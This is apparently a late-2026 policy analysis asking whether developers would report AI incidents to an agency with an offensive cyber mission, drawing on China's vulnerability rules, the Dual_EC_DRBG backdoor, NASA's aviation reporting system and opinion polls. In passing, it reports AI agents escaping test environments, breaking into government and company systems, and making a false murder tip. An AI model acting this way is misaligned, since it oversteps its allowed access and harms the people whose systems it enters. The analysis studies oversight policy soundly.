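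3. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence service. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies both attack and defence.

The text of the rules and the partners' published membership lists are good evidence that this route can carry reports to organisations that hack. Cary and Del Rosso infer that those organisations use the reports, and argue that they "would be negligent" not to.

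Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT/CC published a few hundred entries a year on flaws in industrial control systems (the computers that run factories and power plants) from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022, the first full year of the rules. If the ministry had been telling the makers about these flaws, the makers would have released patches and CNCERT/CC would then have published the entries. One foreign company that complied with the rules said it received no reports in return about flaws that others had found in its products. The drop and the company's account suggest that the ministry collects more than it passes on for repair. But Cary and Del Rosso also describe rivalry between the Chinese databases, and bureaucratic trouble could explain part of the drop.

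The MSS also receives flaws independently of the two-day rule, through the CNNVD, a separate database it runs with the help of 151 private companies. To join the top tier, a company must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the MSS receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. No outsider has counted the actual submissions. The 2021 rules also encourage other people who find flaws to report them to the CNNVD and other databases.

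### Delayed and altered entries

The best evidence about what the MSS does with such information comes from the publication dates in its own database. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), who worked for the security company Recorded Future, compared this database with the American National Vulnerability Database in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*. They studied 17,940 flaws that both databases had published over two years. On average, the Chinese database published a flaw 13 days after it became public and the American one took 33 days, but the Chinese database published fewer than half of the flaws first.

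Moriuchi and Ladd then looked for unusually long delays. They found 268 flaws that the American database published within six days but the Chinese database took more than 28 days to publish. The Chinese database published one of them, a flaw in Microsoft Office, 57 days after its disclosure. During that time, a suspected Chinese hacking group used the flaw against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The longest delay, 236 days, was for software on Android phones that secretly sent users' text messages to a server in China.

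Some of the statistics are weaker than they look. About 43% of the 268 flaws were of high severity, compared with a third of all flaws, and Moriuchi and Ladd put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.016%. But they had selected flaws that the American database published quickly, and it publishes severe flaws fastest. The group would therefore have been unusually severe even if the Chinese database had treated every flaw alike.

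Comparing flaws that a company announced at the same time avoids much of this problem. Cisco announced several on 5 April 2017, and the American database published all of them within two days. The Chinese database published the minor ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148. It followed the same pattern for groups of flaws from Microsoft and Linux.

The two researchers also examined 32 flaws that Chinese hacking groups had exploited. The American database was first to publish 31 of them, which the researchers took as a sign of interference. But the American database was also first for 11 of 13 flaws exploited by a group linked to the NSA, which the MSS had no obvious reason to protect. The Chinese database also published 30 of the 32 within six days.

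The study covered only flaws that were already public somewhere, so it can't show whether the MSS uses secret ones. A delay would mainly have hurt people who relied on the Chinese database for warnings, most of them in China and nearby countries.

A few months later, Recorded Future checked the dates again. Its *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that somebody had backdated 267 of the 268 publication dates by an average of 57 days, which hid the delays. The same had happened to 72 of 75 more recent flaws with long delays. The researchers found no changes in a sample of flaws without unusual delays.

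That is strong evidence of falsification. The motive is less certain, because an office embarrassed by a report on its slowness might also have changed the dates. But the database shared a building, a floor and phone numbers with an MSS office, and the delays were longest for the flaws most useful to hackers. Its officials did not respond to questions, according to CyberScoop's *China's national vulnerability database is merely a tool for its intelligence agencies*. Moriuchi told SC Media that the case was the clearest example yet of why an intelligence service should not manage public warnings about flaws.

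### Did the 2021 rules produce more attacks?

Microsoft (2022) reported that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the previous year and said this "likely reflects" the first full year of the reporting rules. It gave five examples but no count of Chinese zero-days before and after the rules took effect. In one example, a flaw in the file transfer program Serv-U, the attacks came in July 2021, before the rules applied. In another, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange within days of its appearance at a Chinese hacking contest, so they could have learned of it from the contest rather than through the reporting rules.

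Mandiant, another security company, counted 55 zero-days exploited by attackers of all kinds in 2022, down from 81 in 2021. Chinese use could have risen while everyone else's fell, but the total does not support Microsoft's claim. Cimpanu was unconvinced because Chinese agencies can easily buy flaws from private contractors who will keep quiet about them. China's foreign ministry did not answer questions about the claim, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

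The best-known test of the rules was a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used in thousands of other products. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found the flaw and told the program's maintainers, the Apache Software Foundation, on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* says Chinese officials told the board, an American government panel, that Alibaba had notified the industry ministry on 13 December. The ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from its information-sharing platform for six months for reporting the flaw late, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Suffers Government Crackdown Over Log4j*.

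The panel reviewed classified and public information and found no evidence that Chinese government hackers had exploited the flaw before 9 December. This doesn't necessarily show restraint, because the ministry had no secret to pass on if it heard about the flaw only after everyone else. CBS News reported that the panel still worried the two-day rule would give the Chinese government "a window in which to exploit vulnerabilities" before defenders could patch them.

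American officials have sometimes claimed more than the public evidence shows. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. That may be true, and the commission may have had better sources. The public studies support only the conclusion that reports can reach the MSS, and that the operators of its database delayed publishing serious flaws and then hid the delays. None traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

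Microsoft has nevertheless limited its early warnings about flaws in its products, which it gives security companies so that they can protect their customers. It imposed the limits in July 2025, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). They apply to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* explains that these companies now get a general written description when the patch comes out. Chinese defenders therefore get less information, and get it later, partly because of a reporting rule that their government says is for defence.

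### The NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG

In the American case, the NSA gave advice rather than receiving reports. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It was much slower than the others, and its main parameters came with no explanation.

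Those parameters were two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a mathematical object widely used in encryption. It's easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s and does two things in each round:

1. It outputs most of the digits of the x-coordinate of sQ.
2. It calculates sP and uses the x-coordinate as the next secret number.

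Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person sees the output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP,

which contains the next secret number. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator produces. An outsider can't calculate d from P and Q, but whoever created the two points could have chosen them so as to know it.

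Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Their attack on a version whose d they knew needed only about 32 bytes of output. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a back door, and said they didn't know whether the designers had been aware of the problem. Two Certicom employees had already described the same trick in a 2005 patent application. NIST kept the method in its standard anyway. The standard let users create their own points, but products had to use the published ones to get federal certification.

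In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The newspaper said the NSA had become the standard's "sole editor". The leaked documents also described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence the design of commercial products. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly using a flawed generator.

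NIST advised people to stop using the method within days of the first report and removed it from the draft standard in April 2014. It said it would never deliberately weaken a standard. In 2015 the NSA's former research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to stop supporting the method after 2007 "regrettable", but he didn't admit to a back door.

The case is strong but remains circumstantial, because nobody has publicly produced the number d for the official points. The weakness is mathematically certain for anyone who knows d, the NSA supplied the points, and the reported memos and payment suggest that it badly wanted people to use them. In 2014, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues tested how well such a back door would work by putting their own points into several widely used encryption products. They decrypted the traffic from all but one, where a bug blocked the attack.

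Others besides the NSA could exploit Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper, which makes network equipment, had built it into its firewalls with a different point Q. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced that point with one of their own, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had linked the intruders to China.

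### What NIST's review said about the NSA

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review how it had approved the method. The committee's July 2014 report included separate assessments from a panel of experts. The cryptographer Ron Rivest, one of the panel, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed the method to leak keys to itself and nobody else. Another expert concluded that NIST had deferred to the NSA instead of using its own judgement, even after clear warning signs.

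The committee said that NIST could still seek advice from the NSA, which has some of the world's best cryptographers, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. It recommended hiring more cryptographers and reviewing the law that requires NIST to consult the NSA. NIST later promised to identify the NSA's contributions to its standards.

This history matters for AI because NIST still works with the NSA. The two agencies wrote the October 2026 guidance on control incidents with CISA. That guidance is public, so anyone can judge its advice, and nothing suggests that it contains a hidden weakness. The NSA's secret benchmark for frontier models is more like the unexplained points of 2006. A civilian agency that couldn't repeat the tests would have to rely on the NSA's judgment about which capabilities were dangerous and which safeguards were enough.

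### Flaws the NSA has reported for repair

NSA advice has sometimes made encryption stronger. In the 1970s the agency helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected that it had weakened part of the design. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered a powerful attack and found that this part resisted it unusually well. But according to a declassified NSA history, the agency had also pressed for a key of 48 bits instead of 64, which would be easier to break by trying every possibility. The final standard used 56 bits.

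The Windows flaw that the NSA reported in January 2020 was useful for attack. Windows uses digital certificates to check who made a program or runs a website. When it compared a certificate with one it trusted, it failed to check all the elliptic curve parameters. An attacker could choose parameters that made a false certificate look genuine, and pass off malicious software as the work of a trusted company. CISA gave civilian agencies ten business days to install the patch. Microsoft said it had seen no attacks using the flaw before the patch.

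The disclosure came three months after the NSA opened its Cybersecurity Directorate. The agency had merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016. The new directorate gave defence a separate leader again, but both sides still answered to the same director. The directorate's first head, Anne Neuberger, let Microsoft say publicly that the NSA had found the flaw, partly to build trust. The directorate also publishes warnings about foreign hackers. In October 2020 it listed 25 known flaws that Chinese government hackers were using, so that companies could check whether they had patched them.

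The NSA also reported four serious flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, which Microsoft fixed in April 2021. Microsoft had also found two of them itself. In October 2022 it fixed a flaw in Windows printing software that the NSA had reported, and it later found that Russian military hackers had been using the flaw since at least June 2020. In Britain, the cyber security centre inside GCHQ reported BlueKeep in 2019, a Windows flaw that could have let an attack spread from one computer to another, as WannaCry did.

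These cases show that an agency with an offensive mission can give up flaws its hackers would have wanted. If the NSA knew that Russia was already using the printing flaw, it had little to gain by keeping the flaw secret, because the harm was already happening. The Windows certificate flaw is better evidence of restraint, since there were no known attacks. But the NSA chose which disclosures to publicise, and outsiders can't see the flaws it kept, such as EternalBlue before it was stolen. So the record is consistent with an agency that usually reports flaws but keeps the most valuable ones, where a conflict of interest matters most.

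### Europe's new duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union now has its own duty to report flaws before they are fixed. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national cyber security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

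In October 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, more than fifty experts published an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They included people from Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They warned that dozens of government agencies would get access to a continuously updated database of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could use for spying and criminals or foreign governments could steal. They also feared that companies would become less willing to work with independent researchers. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offence, and for the reporting deadline to be 72 hours after a fix became public.

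The final law addressed some of these concerns. It defines an exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's good-faith test doesn't trigger the duty to report. Companies need to include very little in the first warning, and only general information about the flaw and the attack in the 72-hour report. They can also mark information as sensitive. The national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons, and in exceptional cases can limit what ENISA sees.

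But lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and did not include the ban on intelligence or offensive use. The law requires confidentiality, which limits who may see a report, but the ban would also have limited what a legitimate recipient could do with it. The law allows limits on what ENISA sees to protect a country's essential interests, which could include a sensitive investigation or an intelligence operation. Some national teams also work close to intelligence services. Sweden moved its national cyber security centre into its signals intelligence agency in 2024, and one of Spain's response teams belongs to the country's intelligence service. That alone doesn't mean that spies in either country read the reports.

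The European reporting duty is probably less useful to an attacker than the Chinese one, because it covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, whereas Chinese makers must report every flaw they find. An exploited flaw may still work against other targets until users install a patch, but the product's maker knows about it and defenders are looking for it.

AI agents could make it less clear when the duty applies. If OpenAI's agents had exploited the flaw in Artifactory after 11 September instead of in July, JFrog might have had to decide whether an AI agent counts as a "malicious actor".

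By early December 2026 the duty had applied for less than three months, too short a time to judge whether agencies are misusing it. Recorded Future needed two years of publication dates to find the pattern in China's database, and six years passed between the public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG and the leaked documents. The European Commission must report by September 2028 on how well the platform works and on the effects of national teams' decisions to delay sharing.

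## Would developers report less?

Some developers would probably report less to an agency that pursues offensive AI, but they would be more likely to leave out details than to stop reporting. They would have little reason to fear offensive use of a report about an unfinished visa form, but more reason to worry if the report contained a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw. Even then, lawsuits may worry them more than the agency's mission does.

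### How a developer decides

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents broke into another company's system during a test, and nobody outside knows yet. Its lawyers and executives would probably ask questions like these:

1. How likely is it that somebody else will find out? The victim may have logs, and an employee may talk.
2. What would happen then? The developer could face a fine, and customers would trust it less for having kept quiet.
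3. What would a report cost? A plaintiff or prosecutor might use it as evidence. It might also leak, or reveal trade secrets about how the company trains and tests its models.
4. If the government is a large customer, would it retaliate, for example by cancelling a contract?
5. What else might the agency do with the report? It might leave a flaw open that endangers the developer's own users, or ask for a model that the developer doesn't want to supply. If the public found out, the developer would share the blame.

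We can turn these questions into a simple model. Let L be the ordinary cost of disclosure, including liability, leaks, lost secrets and retaliation. Let O be the extra cost that the developer expects from offensive use of the report. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover the incident anyway, and P the penalty for having hidden it, including the damage to the company's reputation. A developer that hides an incident and gets caught pays both L and P, so it reports when

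L + O < p × (L + P).

O appears only on the left because we assume the developer will have fixed the flaw by the time outsiders hear of the incident. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with L set at 4.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of offensive use (O = 0), P = 12, p = 30% | 4 | 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 | Report |
| Fear of offensive use (O = 2), P = 12, p = 30% | 6 | 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 | Stay silent |
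| Same fear, higher penalty (P = 20), p = 30% | 6 | 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 | Report |
| Same fear, higher penalty (P = 20), p = 10% | 6 | 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 | Stay silent |

Fear of offensive use changes the decision in the second row because the choice was already close. If L were 1, the developer would report despite the fear (3 against 3.9). If L were 10, it would stay silent even without the fear (10 against 6.6).

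A higher penalty can outweigh the fear, but only if there is a reasonable chance of discovery. To cancel out the fear, the penalty has to rise by O divided by p, the chance of discovery. The increase is about 7 when p is 30%, and 20 when it is 10%. Penalties therefore work best for incidents with an outside victim, who may notice the damage. They work badly for capability reports, because few outsiders would learn that an unreleased model had done well on a hacking test. Capability reports are also among the reports that an agency with an offensive mission would most want.

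A developer can also send a partial report. It might give the date and a summary on time but leave out the jailbreak prompt or the details of the flaw. The agency would find this hard to punish because it wouldn't know what was missing. The number of reports could stay the same while they became less useful for mitigation.

A developer could tell the software's maker about a flaw at once and give the agency the technical details only after the maker had patched it, when the flaw would be much less useful for attack. This delay would do the public little harm, unless the agency knew something that made the repair more urgent.

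### When the agency is also a customer

Several frontier developers supply the Pentagon, and a Pentagon official is designing the reporting system. These contractors have some reasons to report more readily than other companies. They already have government contacts and staff with security clearances. Their contracts may already require them to report certain problems. They also have more to lose if their customer hears about an incident from somebody else.

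A capability report can even help a contractor make a sale, because telling the Pentagon that a new model finds zero-days better than any rival's both warns of a danger and advertises the model. O could be negative for this contractor, because it hopes the Pentagon will pay for offensive use. It would have a reason to report the capability quickly, and perhaps to exaggerate it.

Incident reports make a model harder to sell, because an agent that ignored its limits is a less attractive product. If an agent hacked its way out of a test environment, a developer negotiating a sale might describe its hacking skill in full but play down the escape as a mistake in the test setup. The developer might also delay the report until the contract was signed. Officials who wanted the model might not press for more details.

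A developer might also be less candid about how it fixed a problem. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use, another supplier might hesitate to report that its fix was to train its model to refuse more requests.

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that developers don't strongly fear retaliation. In October it told the government about its models' unauthorised actions, even though it was still in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But those incidents involved almost nothing an attacker could use, and the agencies whose websites the models had visited might have discovered the activity themselves. We can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have been as open about a valuable zero-day.

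### Why pilots report to NASA

The best-known case of a government changing who receives reports in order to get more of them comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting programme that followed.

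The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a national reporting programme on 30 April 1975. The agency promised not to discipline pilots or air traffic controllers who reported a violation in time, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. The main pilots' union was still sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports, according to Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

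The FAA came to the same view. It explained in the circular announcing the change that a third party would better protect people's anonymity and so increase the flow of information. NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, took over on 15 April 1976 and renamed the programme the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA had promised immunity from the start, but that had not been enough because pilots also cared about who was making the promise.

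A report to the ASRS now goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the person who filed the report to ask for more detail.
4. NASA cuts off the part of the form with the person's name and returns it as proof of filing.
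5. NASA removes other identifying details from the reports it selects for its public database, and destroys the originals.

According to an FAA web page, the FAA pays for most of NASA's aviation safety reporting system but is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to tell it. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

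If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will waive the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must prove that they filed a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. This rewards people for reporting a mistake before they know whether anyone has noticed it.

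The programme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. Only about 7% of the reports reach the public database, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

These numbers show that people will report their own mistakes to a government body they trust. They don't show how much the move to NASA contributed, because NASA's figures leave out the year when the FAA received the reports itself. Some of the later growth must have other causes, such as online forms and the reports that airlines' internal programmes now pass on to NASA.

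The comparison with AI has limits. Pilots feared punishment, which resembles a developer's fear of prosecutors more than its fear of offensive use. Anonymity would also protect a developer much less than it protects a pilot. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of an unreleased model might identify the company. Anonymity also wouldn't prevent offensive use, since an attacker can exploit a flaw without knowing who reported it. To address the fear of offensive use, an AI version of the ASRS would have to protect what reports contain as well as who filed them.

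NASA also compares its system with airlines' internal programmes and warns that a company may be tempted to suppress safety information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Similarly, an AI developer might soften an engineer's frank account of an incident before sending it to the government.

### The decline in cyber threat sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a more recent American programme, lost many of its participants, though probably not because they feared offensive use. CISA set up the free service in 2016, after Congress passed the 2015 cyber information-sharing law. Companies and government agencies use it to exchange indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hacker's server) and ways to block the attack.

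The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) contains these figures:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
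| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In an earlier report, the inspector general who audits CISA's parent department concluded that participation fell between 2020 and 2022 partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. CISA had also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explaining why, and one major organisation discovered it only through its own research, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

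The pause in promotion can't explain most of the decline, because the number of participants had already halved by the end of 2021. The lack of a strategy might explain it, but the inspector general couldn't interview CISA's senior managers about their decisions.

The number of indicators fell for a different reason. A key federal agency stopped supplying them because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its system into AIS. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal part of the collection shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, points out that the drop followed a handover between two federal partners. The outgoing partner had shared about 9 million indicators in 2021, and the new one shared 16,697 in 2022.

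The recovery in 2024 also depended largely on a single participant, a private security platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. The total number of indicators is therefore a poor measure of how willing companies in general are to share.

The inspector general didn't name distrust of the government as a cause. Federal agencies also left the service slightly faster than other participants between 2020 and 2021, which would be odd if the main problem were companies' distrust. But he couldn't rule out distrust. For the 2025 report, he asked 135 participants for their views and only 10 replied, all private organisations. Those he interviewed said the service was useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

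CISA told the inspector general that it regularly shares indicators with the FBI and the NSA. The number of participants nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020. If CISA was already sharing indicators with those agencies then, the growth is modest evidence that companies will tolerate a recipient with an offensive mission. The evidence is only modest because indicators mostly describe what attackers are already doing, so they are less useful for attack than a zero-day.

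CISA officials said that even some federal agencies prefer to share information only with other federal agencies and are reluctant to add anything to the collection that private participants can see. Others lacked the staff or thought they had nothing valuable to add.

The SANS Institute criticised the earlier audit for treating AIS as CISA's only way of exchanging threat information in real time. Organisations that left AIS might have kept sharing through other channels, so a fall in its use doesn't necessarily mean they became more secretive.

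### Late disclosures in 2026

AI developers have often been slow to disclose incidents, even to recipients with no offensive mission. CNA reported that companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

OpenAI's notice to Australia is the clearest example. In June 2026 one of its agents gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that delivers welfare and health payments, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites the *Guardian*. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for between two and seven weeks before it told the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the effect on privacy was minor and the agent did not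 appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

A penalty for late reporting could shorten the second part of that delay. It would shorten the first part less, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. If the deadline ran from the date of the breach, though, the penalty might encourage better monitoring.

Slow detection is easy to confuse with concealment. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, says that Anthropic hid its model's false murder tip from Philadelphia police for more than two months. Anthropic says it discovered the tip only nine days before it told the police. If that is true, most of the delay came from slow detection, and Anthropic was not hiding the tip during that part of the delay.

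Neither case is good evidence that developers fear offensive use. The natural recipients were an Australian government and a city police force, and the information would have been little help in an attack. Embarrassment, legal advice and slow internal reviews are simpler explanations. The cases do suggest that developers would report some incidents late whoever received them, so changing the recipient would not solve the whole problem.

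Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed. These include considering mandatory reports within fixed periods, and a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent a model from causing harm. The offence could discourage developers from reporting, even with a penalty for missing the deadline, because a prompt report could give prosecutors evidence against them.

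### The liability relief of November 2026

American officials seem to recognise that fear of legal trouble discourages reporting. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, they advised agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next twelve months, and possibly longer. Shorouk News reports that an unnamed official told Bloomberg the agencies' existing standards for taking action after an incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

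Press accounts differ on whom the advice covers. According to Bloomberg, the aim was to encourage AI companies to report. CNA, citing a statement from an administration spokesperson, says officials discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

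If the relief covers only victims, in a case like the July attack it would protect Hugging Face but not OpenAI. Victims might report more of what AI agents do to their systems, but the agents' developers wouldn't be any more willing to report. In any version, the officials were only advising agencies, and their advice doesn't stop private lawsuits.

Liability relief could still have a large effect, as the model shows. The developer in the second row of the table stays silent because it fears offensive use. If relief cuts L from 4 to 2 only for companies that report, reporting costs 4 and silence still costs 4.8, so the developer reports. If L also falls for companies that hide an incident and get caught, the expected cost of silence falls to 4.2 and the developer only slightly prefers to report. So liability relief can make up for a fear of offensive use without removing its cause, and it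 works better when companies have to report to get it.

A developer could reasonably expect that a report to the Super Intelligence Force might reach a prosecutor, because other parts of the government are preparing to enforce the law against developers. The Justice Department's AI task force will deal with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf and organise criminal and civil cases that involve AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Scott Kupor, one of the Super Intelligence Force's vice chairs, said the force would coordinate with law enforcement bodies to make the rules clear to the industry, as quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

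Jay Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, according to MeriTalk, and in the same interview he called the government "the cop on the beat". The FAA tried to combine the roles of receiving candid reports and enforcing the rules in 1975, and gave up within a year.

### What developers have said about the recipient

Developers have said that liability and competition could discourage them from sharing information, but they have said much less about which agency should receive it. The fullest joint statement is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In it, the forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability",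 but doesn't mention offensive use.

The forum also argues that if sharing information voluntarily can trigger a legal duty to report, companies "will rationally limit what they share". The companies making this claim have an interest in lighter regulation, but the claim agrees with the model, in which a higher L discourages reporting. The forum published the brief in May 2026, before the summer's incidents and before anyone had put Clayton or Emil Michael in charge of a reporting system. The brief does not discuss offensive use, perhaps only because the question had not yet come up.

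The members do limit how they may use information from one another. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, they share information about jailbreaks, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking skills. A recipient may use this information only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and responding to incidents. It may use reports of flaws to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. The members were probably thinking mainly of competitors, since no developer wants a rival to build a better product from its reports. But they evidently care what a recipient does with their information, and a rule like this would also exclude offensive use. The forum is still exploring how to share with governments.

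Individual developers' promises have been vague about who would receive their reports. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, compared their commitments in late 2025. Anthropic had promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its basic security standard. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" about serious dangers it had not mitigated, if doing so would make frontier AI safer. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Both companies' wording would allow them to report to either the NSA or a civilian testing centre, but Google DeepMind's safety condition would give it a reason to withhold information that it expected an agency to use for attack.

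The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to government clearinghouses for another reason, arguing that they give the state a wider view of companies' algorithms and model weights. It prefers a decentralised system in which industry leads in disclosing flaws. This objection is mostly about trade secrets and government power, and it would apply to a civilian recipient too.

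None of this evidence directly measures how much fear of offensive use changes what developers report. Researchers could test this by giving incident-response staff at several developers the same hypothetical case and asking what they would report to a civilian agency and what to the NSA. The case would need to include an unpatched flaw or a working jailbreak, because a harmless incident would give staff no reason to treat the two agencies differently.

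## Would the public and other governments trust the system?

Most Americans want the government to help keep AI safe, but they doubt that it will do so well and would rather have independent experts test the models. Public trust is a separate question from whether anyone can check that the agencies deserve it. Outsiders can now check very little, so even an agency that used every report for mitigation would struggle to prove it.

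### What Americans tell pollsters

The answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked who should run advanced AI systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) described a Gallup poll on who should test them. That poll covered 3,128 adults, according to *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025). Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) asked which institution people trusted most, Fathom (2025) asked about the federal government and technology companies, and CBS News (2026) asked whether government policy would work.

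| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025; 2,000 adults | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first, then multinational and public-private partnerships, ahead of the US government and private firms |
| Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025; 3,128 adults | Who should run safety tests before release? (several answers possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
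| Fathom | August–September 2025; 2,036 people | Trust to provide "effective and appropriate AI governance" | Technology companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Morning Consult | February 2026; 1,976 adults | Most trusted on AI decisions | Independent scientific or ethics board 22%, military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% |
| CBS News | May 2026; 2,064 adults | Will US policy make sure people use AI appropriately? | Two-thirds said probably or certainly not |

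None of these polls asked who should receive reports of AI incidents, and none of the results above gives a figure for the intelligence agencies. An older survey of 2,000 Americans, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, also covered the intelligence agencies. In that survey, 50% trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). The intelligence agencies ranked lower, behind technology companies other than Facebook.

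Trust in the military has not necessarily fallen since then, because the 49% and 14% figures measure different things. Zhang and Dafoe had people rate each institution, so one person could trust several, whereas Morning Consult reported only the institution each person trusted most.

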